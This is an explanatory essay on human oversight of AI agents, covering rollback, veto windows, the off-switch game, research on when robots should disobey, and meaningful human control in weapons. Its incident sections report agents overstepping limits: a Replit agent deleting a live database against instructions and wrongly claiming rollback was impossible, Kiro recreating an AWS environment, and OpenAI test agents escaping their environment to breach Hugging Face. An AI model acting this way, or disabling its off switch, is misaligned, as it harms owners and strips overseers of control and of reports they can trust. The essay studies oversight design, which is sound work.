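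The experiment had only 20 test tasks, and about 220 were needed for a reliable answer. The versions were also so similar that even a random choice could do little harm. The case for requiring a strong verifier therefore rests mainly on logic, since a verdict from a verifier of strength 0 carries no information. The data also don't show how strong a verifier needs to be, and Wang and Qi advise each platform to work out its own minimum.

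After the platform rolled back a change by restoring a stored copy of the agent's instructions, 95% of the 20 test tasks turned out as they had before the change. Two runs of the unchanged agent also matched on 95% of tasks, so the rollback left no measurable difference beyond the normal variation between runs. This is expected because the restored text was identical, but it gives a standard for judging other ways of undoing a change.

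Undoing a change without a stored copy worked less well. The researchers hid the old instructions and had a model write an undo. Its three attempts matched the original agent on 75%, 83% and 90% of 30 tasks, compared with 98% when nothing had changed. The verifier rejected all three, so a platform would have had to keep the bad change or ask a human for help. The three attempts were close rewrites of one another, so the experiment tested only one kind of undo.

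Wang and Qi measured blast radius by putting three accepted changes into use, one at a time, on 50 tasks. The changes altered the outcomes of 24%, 28% and 24% of the tasks. Since 8% of outcomes differed even without a change, the average is about 17 percentage points above noise. Across the three changes, 20 outcomes went from success to failure and 18 from failure to success, so an owner who watched only the average success rate would have noticed almost nothing.

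Suppose the shop's customer-service agent handles 50 requests an hour, and a bad edit to its instructions is live for three hours. At the same rate, about 25 of the 150 requests would end differently, and restoring the old instructions would not change those outcomes.

One weakness of the rule is that it counts an edit to a pricing agent's instructions as recoverable because the shop can restore the text, even if the agent has already sold every kettle at a loss. The conditions for running unattended do not limit how much a change could affect, though changes that could do more harm should face a stronger verifier. Wang and Qi accept that a platform needs to track real side effects, such as refunds, separately. They tested only edits to instructions, in simulations, and did not consider agents that misbehave deliberately. An owner who adopts the rule should therefore ask what an agent could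 do under the new instructions before anyone restored the old ones.

### Veto windows

A *veto window* is a time limit on the owner's later veto. *Instruction-Level Weight Shaping* (Costa, 2025) describes an agent that revises its own instructions after each session. Each revision takes effect immediately, on trial. The system keeps it if users' average rating, on a scale of one to five stars, rises by at least 0.05 stars and the rise is statistically significant. Otherwise the agent gets one attempt to repair the revision, and if that fails, the system restores the earlier instructions. Administrators can reverse an accepted revision with one click, within a window whose length they set.

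Ratings are a slow way to detect harm. If individual ratings typically vary by about one star and the system compares 30 ratings from before a revision with 30 from after, the average has to rise by more than 0.4 of a star for the improvement to be statistically significant. The system would discard many small improvements, which is a cautious default. But a harmful revision would affect users until 30 of them had rated it, and longer if the agent then tried to repair it.

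Costa tried the system on real support work at the software company Adobe, as its only operator. Over about 300 sessions, the system updated its instructions 80 times, and in the early stages Costa rolled back around 25% of the changes it suggested. Costa presents this as a sign that most suggestions were good. But an owner who relies on a later veto would have had to notice a problem in about one early suggestion in four. Costa was an expert who used the agent daily, so an owner who looked at it less often might have missed more of these problems.

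A longer window gives the owner more time to notice a harmful change but does not reduce the harm in the meantime. With a 24-hour window, the shop could sell all its kettles in the first five hours, and a veto after that would make no difference. The shop could instead announce each price change an hour before it takes effect and let the owner object. The owner could then prevent all the harm, but every price change would be delayed by an hour, and an absent owner's silence would still count as consent.

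### Rollback and staged release

Rollback works only if the old version survives. An agent that can edit its own software may damage the code it would need to repair itself, or erase the record of what it did. *EXO* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) protects against this by keeping the agent's history, its saved versions and the mechanism that activates new code where the agent cannot edit them. PocketOS lacked this separation, since the agent could reach its backups.

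Exo also allows *independent rollback*, which means the owner can restore the agent's code, its stored data or its working environment without restoring the other two. A rollback can destroy good work along with bad. For example, if the shop restored its whole database to the moment before the wrong price, it would lose every genuine order placed since then, but restoring only the pricing agent's code would keep those orders. Exo adds each rollback to the agent's history instead of erasing what came before, so the owner can still find out what went wrong.

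By default, Exo checks only that new code builds, meaning that the computer can turn it into a runnable program, so a formula that sets every price at half of cost would pass. Krentsel and colleagues suggest that stronger checks could test the new code in a separate copy of the system or ask a human to approve it. They also note that if an agent hangs, something independent of it must be able to stop it and start a replacement. Their experiments mainly measured how much cheaper and faster the agent became, so they don't show how well rollback limits harm.

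*Staged release* limits how much harm a change can do before anyone notices. The shop applies a change to a small share of customers first and extends it to the others if nothing goes wrong. If only 5% of customers see the £20 kettle, the shop sells 10 an hour at that price instead of 200. An owner who takes 150 minutes to respond then loses £250 instead of £5,000. The loss would take 50 hours to reach £5,000.

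With fewer sales, an alarm may also take longer to go off, and a trial can miss rare faults completely. If a checkout fault affects one order in 1,000 and the trial covers 240 orders, there is only a 21% chance that the fault occurs during the trial. Some changes can't be staged at all. If all the shop's customers share one database, the shop can't delete it for only 5% of them. Nor can it send 5% of a payment to check whether the money is going to the right supplier.

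None of these methods reverses what has already happened outside the system, a limit that Krentsel and colleagues state for Exo. Bhadane and colleagues propose that an engineer, not the agent, record in advance whether each kind of action is *reversible*, *compensable* or *irreversible*, and that more certainty be required before an irreversible one. Changing a price on the shop's website is reversible. Overcharging a customer is compensable, because the shop can give a refund. Sending customers' addresses to a stranger is irreversible, because the shop cannot make the stranger forget them.

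### How long real incidents took

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He reported that the agent deleted his live database even though he had told it to make no further changes. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and it worked. An owner who trusted the agent might have given up. If Lemkin had tested the rollback beforehand, he would have known that it worked.

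Restoring a system can also take far longer than damaging it. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, used the company's coding agent, Kiro, to make changes. The Financial Times reported that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour outage, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

Amazon attributes the incident to "user error, not AI error". It says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool. In a statement reproduced by Engadget, Amazon also disputes the scale, calling the event a brief interruption in one of 39 regions to a single service, which shows customers their cloud costs. Amazon has since required peer review for production access. Neither account breaks down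 the 13 hours into detection, decision and repair, so it is unclear whether a faster decision would have shortened the outage.

Detection was clearly the slowest step when agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the agents' ability to find and exploit security weaknesses, and they got out of the test environment. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives these dates from OpenAI's own investigation:

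| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11–13 | The attack reaches its peak |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 | One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raises an alert |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 | OpenAI announces this publicly |

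OpenAI therefore identified its agents as the attackers a week after the attack's peak had ended. Even an instant shutdown on 20 July would have come too late to prevent the intrusion. OpenAI (2026) acknowledges that Hugging Face had already halted the activity and begun containing the damage when the two companies' teams connected. According to Forlini, OpenAI conceded in a later report that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

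Reuters' account of how OpenAI found out is slightly different. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent hacked Hugging Face, went undetected for days*, Reuters' sources said that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's announcement, and that the companies first communicated about the incident around 20 July. OpenAI said that the Reuters report contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them. The sources also said that OpenAI often runs many tests at once, which produce more data than its staff can easily monitor. If so, OpenAI, like the shop owner, had records of harmful actions mixed in with far more material than anyone could read.

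Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models. OpenAI later deactivated the unreleased model involved and restricted access to it. Hugging Face could replace the credentials, but no rollback could undo the agents' access to the internal datasets.

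## When asking the owner improves the result

An owner can stop some harmful changes and still leave the shop worse off by refusing good changes or approving them too late to be useful. Whether an agent should ask therefore depends on what would happen if it didn't.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced this choice to a game between a machine and a human. The machine is considering an action worth some amount U to the human. It does not know U, which may be negative, but it has a probability for each possible value. It can do one of three things:

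- Act at once, which gives the human U.
- Switch itself off, which gives 0.
- Announce the action and wait. The human then either allows it, which gives U, or switches the machine off, which gives 0.

A perfectly rational human who knows U allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting therefore gives U or 0, whichever is larger. That is never worse than acting, which gives U even when U is negative, and never worse than switching off, which gives 0 even when U is positive. Since this is true for every possible value of U, it is also true on average:

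**average of max(U, 0) ≥ max(average of U, 0)**

Suppose a price change has a 90% chance of earning the shop £10 and a 10% chance of losing it £50. Making the change without asking earns £4 on average, and dropping it earns nothing. If asking is free, asking an owner who always judges correctly earns £9 on average, because the owner prevents every loss. If the agent already knew whether the change was good, asking would add nothing.

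Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied when a machine would leave its own off switch working. A machine that aims to serve the human, but is unsure what the human wants, does better by leaving the switch alone, because it can learn from the human's decision. A machine that is certain of its objective learns nothing from the decision, and has a reason to disable the switch if the human might press it by mistake. The result applies to machines designed with this aim and this uncertainty, so it does not show that today's language-model agents will defer to anyone. But an owner can use the same calculation to work out the value of being asked.

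### An owner who makes mistakes

The guarantee fails if the owner can be wrong. An owner who decided about the price change by tossing a coin would earn £2 on average, half of what the agent would earn without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

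Asking a fallible owner can still help. An owner who blocks 60% of harmful price changes and 3% of good ones earns £6.73 on average. If the owner caught only 13.6% of the harmful ones, as the testers in Anthropic's trial did, the average would be £4.41, only 41p more than without asking.

For a machine whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula:

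**advantage of asking = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × chance of being overruled**

Responsiveness is how strongly the human's chance of approving an action rises with its true value. The last term is what the machine would lose if the human overruled its best guess just as often but at random. Asking is therefore most useful when the machine is unsure and the human's decisions reflect the action's true value. Too much confidence in its own estimates makes a machine hard to correct, but too little makes it ineffective, so designers can't simply make machines as unsure as possible.

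Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the machine's best choice depends on only five statistics. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to a series of decisions. The human may choose not to check, and the agent learns from rewards when to ask.

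The original game also assumes that the human knows what the action is worth. But a shop owner may not know that a competitor cut its prices an hour ago, even though the pricing agent has that data. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) covers the case where human and machine each have information the other lacks, and works out when deferring is best for the two as a team. Its exact results apply only to single decisions that do not affect later ones, which excludes a price cut that empties the warehouse.

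### Whether an agent should ever disobey

An agent might do better by sometimes ignoring an owner who makes mistakes. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives a series of orders, infers the owner's preferences from them, and decides each time whether to obey. They prove that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the owner is perfectly rational. An imperfect owner gives some mistaken orders, and a robot that has learned from the whole series can correct them. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the owner.

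This works if the robot's model includes everything the owner cares about. When Milli and colleagues left out some of the relevant features, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features did much less damage. The robot became more obedient but still did better than one that always obeyed.

If a pricing agent has data only on costs, sales and competitors, its data leaves out the shop owner's promise not to undercut a supplier. The agent would therefore treat the owner's refusal to cut a price as a mistake.

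Milli and colleagues suggest a way for the robot to detect that its model is incomplete. During a trial period, the robot obeys every order but also calculates what it would have done if that order were its only evidence about the owner. With the estimation method they recommend, the calculated action should nearly always match the order. If it often doesn't, the owner's orders don't fit the robot's model, so the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. In simulations, this test improved results when the model lacked features, and it didn't worsen results after the trial period when the model was complete.

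They conclude that machines should eventually learn when to disobey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. That seems right for the shop, because even an agent with a better record than the owner's can't easily tell whether the owner is making a mistake or has a reason the agent doesn't know about.

### What one verdict is worth

The comparison must include the value of the shop owner's time, *c* each time the agent asks. Let *p* be the share of changes that are harmful, *L* the loss from a harmful change and *G* the gain from a harmless one. The owner blocks a share *h* of the harmful changes (the catch rate) and a share *f* of the harmless ones (the false-rejection rate).

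Without asking, the average change is worth (1 − p)G − pL. With asking, the shop keeps the gain from the harmless changes the owner accepts and suffers the loss from the harmful ones the owner misses, so the average is (1 − p)(1 − f)G − p(1 − h)L − c. Subtracting one from the other shows that asking is better if

**p·h·L > (1 − p)·f·G + c**

The left side is the loss the owner prevents. The right side is the gain the owner wrongly blocks, plus the cost of asking.

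The table is based on a harmful change losing £100, a harmless one earning £1, and the owner wrongly blocking 3% of harmless changes. It shows the most that one request to the owner can cost before accepting the change without asking becomes the better choice. All the inputs are invented except the 13.6%.

| Share of changes that are harmful | Owner catches 60% | Owner catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
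| 1%, as among all the shop's changes | £0.57 | £0.11 |
| 7.5%, as in the owner's queue | £4.47 | £0.99 |

If the owner's time is worth £24 an hour, a ten-minute review costs £4. For a change picked from all 400, 57p pays for about 85 seconds of the owner's attention, and 11p for about 16. For a change from the queue, spending £4 on a review is better than accepting the change unread if the owner catches 60% of the harmful ones.

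Asking the owner must also give a better result than rejecting every change, which is equivalent to switching the machine off. When 1% of changes are harmful, the average unreviewed change loses a penny in this example, so rejecting them all is slightly better than accepting them all, and both limits in the top row fall by a penny. For the queue, rejecting everything is better than asking, even if the owner's time is free. If the owner catches 60% of the harmful changes, the shop still loses about £2.10 per queued change, because the missed harm costs an average of £3 per change and the accepted harmless changes earn an average of only 90p. Reviewing the queue is worthwhile only if its harmless changes earn more. At £10 each, a ten-minute review by this owner would be narrowly better than either accepting or rejecting everything.

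The catch rate, *h*, will probably fall if *p* does, because of the rarity effect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI also erodes the skills people need to oversee it. If so, an owner who still relied on their first-month catch rate a year later would overestimate the value of their reviews.

The inequality covers only the value of single verdicts. It leaves out deterrence, since staff may configure agents more carefully if they know the owner will look, and legitimacy, since customers may accept a decision more readily when a person answers for it. An average also understates a loss large enough to close the shop.

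### The price of a slow answer

Delay affects the two sides of the inequality differently. Let *s* be the share of the loss that the owner's verdict still prevents, and *d* the share of a harmless change's gain that disappears while it waits. Asking is then better if

**p·h·s·L > (1 − p)·[f + (1 − f)·d]·G + c**

Requiring the owner's approval before a change takes effect prevents all the harm from changes the owner rejects (*s* = 1), but good changes lose value while they wait. Letting the owner veto changes afterward avoids that loss (*d* = 0), but a bad change will already have done some of its harm by then.

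For the top row of the table, suppose that the owner catches 60% of harmful changes, that waiting for approval reduces a good change's gain by a tenth, and that vetoing a harmful change later prevents half its harm. Ignoring the cost of the owner's time, prior approval is then worth 47p more per change than accepting everything, and a later veto is worth 27p more. A later veto becomes the better of the two if a harmful change loses less than about £32. If it loses more than about £216, refusing every change is better than either. On these numbers, an owner should require prior approval for changes that could do serious damage and let minor ones go ahead subject to a veto.

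*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that oversight can be burdensome enough to undermine the main reason for using agents, which is that they work on their own. This is most likely where each change is worth little, as with edits to product descriptions.

### Why a busy owner approves what an agent proposes

The inequality treats the owner's verdict as independent of the agent, but an owner who knows little about a proposal may have good reason to follow the agent's advice. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model this in companies. Their term for effective authority is *real authority*. The model has a principal, such as a company's owner, and an agent, such as a manager:

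1. A contract gives one of them the right to choose a project.
2. Both investigate the possible projects, which look identical at first. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the agent with probability e. Each can raise their own probability by making more effort. If they fail, they learn nothing.
3. The one without the right to decide passes on as much information as they like.
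4. The one with the right chooses a project, or none.

The principal's favourite project earns her B. The agent's favourite earns her αB on average, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely their interests agree. If she keeps the right to decide, her expected profit is

**E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of her own investigation**

A principal who is informed picks the project she prefers, but otherwise she approves whatever the agent proposes, because it is better than nothing and a blind choice could be disastrous. The agent then has real authority, although the principal keeps the formal right to decide. A principal who supervises more people can investigate each proposal less, so she is informed less often and real authority moves to the agents. Urgency also gives agents more real authority, because a long investigation uses up time in which the project would have earned money.

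Interfering less also has a benefit. The agent gains from making a proposal only if the principal is uninformed and lets it through, so the agent works harder when E is low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B is £100 and that the agent's chance of finding something always equals the principal's chance of being uninformed. Before the cost of investigating, the principal earns:

| Principal's chance of being informed | Agent's chance of being informed | Interests agree closely (α = 0.9) | Interests agree less (α = 0.5) |
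|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | £74.40 | £68 |
| 20% | 80% | £77.60 | £52 |

A principal who interferes less does better here when she and the agent want similar things, and worse when they don't. Aghion and Tirole show that a principal does best with somewhat more subordinates than she can comfortably supervise, because being overloaded makes her promise not to interfere believable.

The incentive result only partly applies to software agents. Expecting a refusal probably won't make a coding agent put in less effort, unless its training or instructions reward it for getting proposals accepted. The employees who direct the agents might put in less effort, though. Aghion and Tirole also point out that the result reverses when everyone knows in advance what counts as wrongdoing, as with embezzlement, which closer monitoring reduces.

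Approving blindly is sensible in their main model because the agent's favourite project never harms the principal. They note that if some projects would harm her, an uninformed principal can instead approve only when the agent supplies checkable information that rules out the harm. Likewise, a shop owner with no time to study a price change could refuse any that arrives without a current supplier's invoice, and so avoid approving a £20 price for kettles that cost £30.

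### What the owner is allowed to answer

An owner who may only say yes or no can contribute less than one who helps shape the work. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies human roles using the *oracle machine*, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause and ask an outside source a question, and here the source is a human. The classification depends on how often the human's answers can change the program's result, other than by stopping it.

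| Role | What the human can do | Example: planning a car journey |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Let the program finish, or stop it | Accept or reject one route |
| Endpoint action | Give one answer at the end, which becomes the result | Choose among several routes |
| Involved interaction | Answer repeated questions that shape the result | Help decide where to go, when to leave and where to stop |

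By this classification, a shop owner who approves or refuses finished price changes is only a trivial monitor. Chiodo and colleagues recommend more involvement where possible, because repeated questions reveal what the program is doing and let people add what they know. An agent that asked about obligations to suppliers before setting prices would learn about the owner's promise in time to keep it. Asking in stages is also easier for people. Twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish more than a million possibilities, too many for anyone to choose from in a list.

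This recommendation rests on theory and case studies, not on a measured improvement in results. Asking more questions also takes more resources, and Chiodo and colleagues accept that it can tire people. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer a rule in *The Ineliminable Anchor* for spacing checks over a long task. If each step has at least a 95% chance of being right, given that all the earlier ones were, the chance that every step is right stays above 50% for 13 steps and may drop below it at the 14th. A designer who wants at least even odds that all the steps between checks are right would check every 13 steps, though a shop would presumably want better odds for payments.

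The word "trivial" also understates the value of being able to stop a change. Correctly refusing a change that would do serious harm is worth a great deal, and Chiodo and colleagues themselves call stopping a crucial safety role. Refusing is also easier than correcting, because the owner only needs to recognise that something is wrong, not know what would be right.

Asking the owner can improve the result only if the arrangement is workable. Chiodo and colleagues sort failures into those of the machine, the workflow, the interface, the human and outside pressures, and show how these combined when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but didn't recognise her as a pedestrian, and it warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver had been looking down, but the warning left virtually no time to respond.

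### Whether people and machines do better together

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, warn policymakers against adding a human on the assumption that a person and a machine will make up for each other's weaknesses. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) supports the warning. It pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination tended to do better than either alone. When the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. Combining the two led to losses in tasks that involved making decisions and gains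 in tasks that involved creating something.

Those systems were much weaker than current ones, so the effect sizes are out of date. The pattern may well persist, because a weaker partner with the final say will sometimes overrule a correct answer, and owners will more often be the weaker partner as AI improves.

Anthropic's trial is newer evidence about agents. The human testers were clearly weaker than the classifier, and adding their verdicts to the classifier's barely raised the catch rate. Adding them couldn't have lowered it, because a command counted as blocked if either a tester or the classifier blocked it. Likewise, an owner who can only reject what a gate has accepted can't lower the catch rate, and can do harm only through false rejections, delay and wasted time, none of which the trial measured. An owner who can also release what the gate has blocked might lower the catch rate.

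### The right to refuse a good change

Suppose an owner insists on approving all 40 changes made each day, and each review costs 50p. If 1% of the changes are harmful and the owner catches only 13.6% of those, then by the inequality, reviewing costs the shop about £16 a day more than accepting everything, though the owner might still be right to insist.

One reason to ask the owner is that somebody has to decide what counts as a gain. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that checking software against a mistaken requirement cannot reveal that the requirement is wrong, and that only the requirement's owner can settle the matter. The claim is that the owner has the right to decide, even though the owner can be wrong. For example, a shop owner may refuse a profitable price because keeping a promise matters more to them.

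Li and colleagues make a related argument that if two situations leave identical records, but the agent has kept to its authorised goal in only one of them, no monitor that reads only the record can be right about both. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help. The shop's logs might look the same whether or not the owner had made the promise, so that fact has to come from outside them. Li and colleagues accept that machines can do the routine checking once someone has supplied such facts, but they reserve for people the authority to set and revise the goal. Their argument therefore supports the owner's control over the agents' goals more strongly than a veto over each change.

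A refusal is harder to defend when it defeats the owner's own aims, for example because the owner misread the proposal. An owner can reply that people are entitled to make some mistakes in their own affairs, just as a competent adult may refuse a medical treatment that would help. The right to refuse also protects the owner when an agent is wrong, which it could not do if it lapsed whenever the agent judged a refusal to be a mistake. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* makes a similar case for a power to stop the system from outside, which still works when someone has compromised the internal checks.

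Agents don't need to ask the owner about every change. An owner can keep the right to refuse and use it rarely, which is little burden. The argument that people should decide their own affairs is also weaker when others bear the loss. If the owner misunderstands a security repair to the checkout and refuses it, thieves may steal the card details of customers who had no say in the decision.

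## Meaningful human control in weapons

An owner can keep the right to refuse a change and still have little control, if they don't understand what they are refusing or can't act in time. Diplomats, soldiers and philosophers have argued since 2013 about how much a person must understand and do to have real control over *autonomous weapons*, which select and attack targets by themselves once a person has activated them. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that such a weapon responds to sensor data and a stored description of its targets. So the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. A drone whose remote pilot chooses every target is not autonomous in this sense, and some autonomous weapons contain no AI.

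### Control over what?

*Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons, proposed a duty in international law to keep individual attacks under "meaningful human control". The group had called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots a year earlier. The new phrase described what people must keep doing, which a ban does not.

The British government's position sounded similar. In June 2013 a minister told Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control, according to Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013). But he also said that some defensive systems could run automatically within parameters set by a person, who would then control the system's limits but not each attack. Article 36 (2015) accepted that its principle seemed compatible with British policy, but insisted that control must be more than "a person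 pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, told the Human Rights Council that human beings should keep "meaningful control over weapons of war" and asked countries to suspend development of autonomous weapons in the meantime, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. Liu and Xu (2025) write in *Human-controllable AI* that by 2014 the phrase had become central to talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers.

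As the phrase "meaningful human control" spread, people often left out the words "individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, warned that speakers might mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions (such as selecting a target), or over individual attacks, and urged them to specify which. The same ambiguity applies to the shop, whose owner might control whether the pricing agent runs, whether it can set prices without asking, or each price it sets. An owner with a reliable off switch has the first kind of control even if they never see the prices.

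### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The American standard is slightly older than Article 36's phrase. A 2012 Pentagon directive required weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the revised version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), keeps those words. It also requires rigorous testing under realistic conditions. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request an operator's input before continuing.

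The directive sets no minimum amount of judgment. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a "flexible term". The flexibility is useful in practice, since a ship under missile attack may have no time for an officer to approve every interception, while a planned attack on a building usually leaves time for review. But a commander can hardly violate a standard that adapts to every situation. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for keeping the old one's ambiguity.

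Even sympathetic readers disagree about what the directive demands. *Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, interprets it as requiring commanders and operators to be able to understand a system, intervene and override it. An essay in the defence journal War on the Rocks emphasises the decision to authorise force before anyone deploys the weapon. It argues that the phrase "human in the loop" implies continuous oversight that even conventional weapons don't have. Nobody can recall an artillery shell once it is fired, but we still hold the person who ordered the shot responsible. If the Lieber Institute is right, a comparable standard for the shop would require the owner to have a working veto. On the essay's view, an owner who configured the agent carefully might already have done enough.

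The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June, so the deadline passed in early September, but the 2023 version still appears to be the latest public text. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee has proposed writing "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. If that passed, the Pentagon could not drop the requirement just by revising its directive.

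A flexible standard also needs people to apply it. A congressional watchdog surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about the Pentagon's separate guidelines for responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The office that helps staff follow the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage. Still, an owner who doesn't know whether anyone will monitor a system can't count on being able to veto its actions later.

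### Two more years of talks

The treaty's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do about autonomous weapons. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements of possible rules, but not on whether the rules should be legally binding. The conference gave experts two more years to develop an international instrument and recommend its legal status, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

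Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so a few opponents could weaken a result that most others supported. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the others.

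The existing laws of war apply in the meantime. They require those who fight to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. None of these rules defines meaningful human control, which Liu and Xu describe as still mainly an academic idea. The United States has criticised the phrase as subjective and ambiguous.

### Tracking and tracing

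Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to make the idea more exact in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for what they do when their action comes from a process that responds to reasons, and when that process is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this to machines with two conditions:

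- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and can properly answer for its effects.

A system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. Suppose the owner has promised not to undercut a supplier, and the pricing agent leaves a kettle at £45. The agent is tracking the promise if it would otherwise have cut the price, but not if it kept the price only because no competitor had cut theirs, even though the owner sees the same price in both cases.

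Neither condition requires a person to approve anything. A shop owner might approve every price change, but if the price would have been the same without the promise, the system does not track the promise. The approvals don't satisfy tracing either if the owner doesn't understand the changes. An engineer at the company that built the agent may understand the agent, but that engineer has never heard of the promise and can't answer for breaking it.

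Another owner approves no prices but sets good limits beforehand. The agent may not undercut this supplier until the end of the month or cut any price by more than 10%. The owner has tested both limits and understands what the agent can do within them. If the promise ended, the owner would remove the first limit and the agent's prices would change. This owner comes much closer to meaningful control than the one who approves everything.

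But limits track only the reasons that somebody has expressed in them, and they depend on accurate facts. The shop's rule against selling below cost failed to stop the £20 kettle because the recorded cost was out of date. The owner could check whether the limits track reasons by changing one reason at a time in a copy of the system. If ending the promise doesn't change any price the agent proposes, the limit may not be working.

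### Whose reasons, and how many

The definition leaves open whose reasons matter. A pricing agent could track an owner's wish to mislead customers, and the owner would then be in control of something harmful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven rule this out by requiring the system to respond to relevant moral reasons, but people also disagree about morality. Both conditions can also be met to different degrees, and the theory sets no threshold. It is therefore unclear whether an agent meets the standard if it tracks the owner's promise to a supplier but not a concern for elderly customers.

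Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later distinguished *proximal* reasons, which are close to a particular action, from *distal* ones, such as plans and values. A self-driving car may respond to every reason to brake or change lanes but not to its passenger's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Likewise, each of a pricing agent's changes could be a sensible response to a competitor, but an owner who judged them one by one might not notice that together they made a shop known for quality look like a discount store.

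In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) rebuild the theory for agents around these distal reasons. They argue that people can't oversee an agent just by reacting to it. Approving each action removes the benefit of delegating, but reviewing overall patterns may reveal harm only after it has happened. In their example, an agent handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. She can't review every reply, and a monthly summary might not show that the agent had told a journalist about unpublished work.

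Baum and colleagues propose that the person overseeing an AI agent write a *normative agenda*, which sets out rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which the agent must ask her. The agent works within this agenda, and she later reviews its actions and recorded justifications and revises the agenda. A manager delegates to an employee in a similar way, but the employee also learns unwritten expectations from colleagues, and the manager can ask whether the employee understands why something matters. Baum and colleagues argue that neither is reliable with an AI agent, so the person has to state those expectations in a form that the agent can follow and she can later check.

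They group the possible failures under specification, translation, compliance and inspection. In the shop, the owner might forget to mention the supplier (specification), or software might apply the limit to list prices but not to discounts (translation). The agent might break a correctly written rule (compliance), or the owner might overlook the breach in the logs (inspection). Each failure needs a different fix, and an approval button alone fixes none of them.

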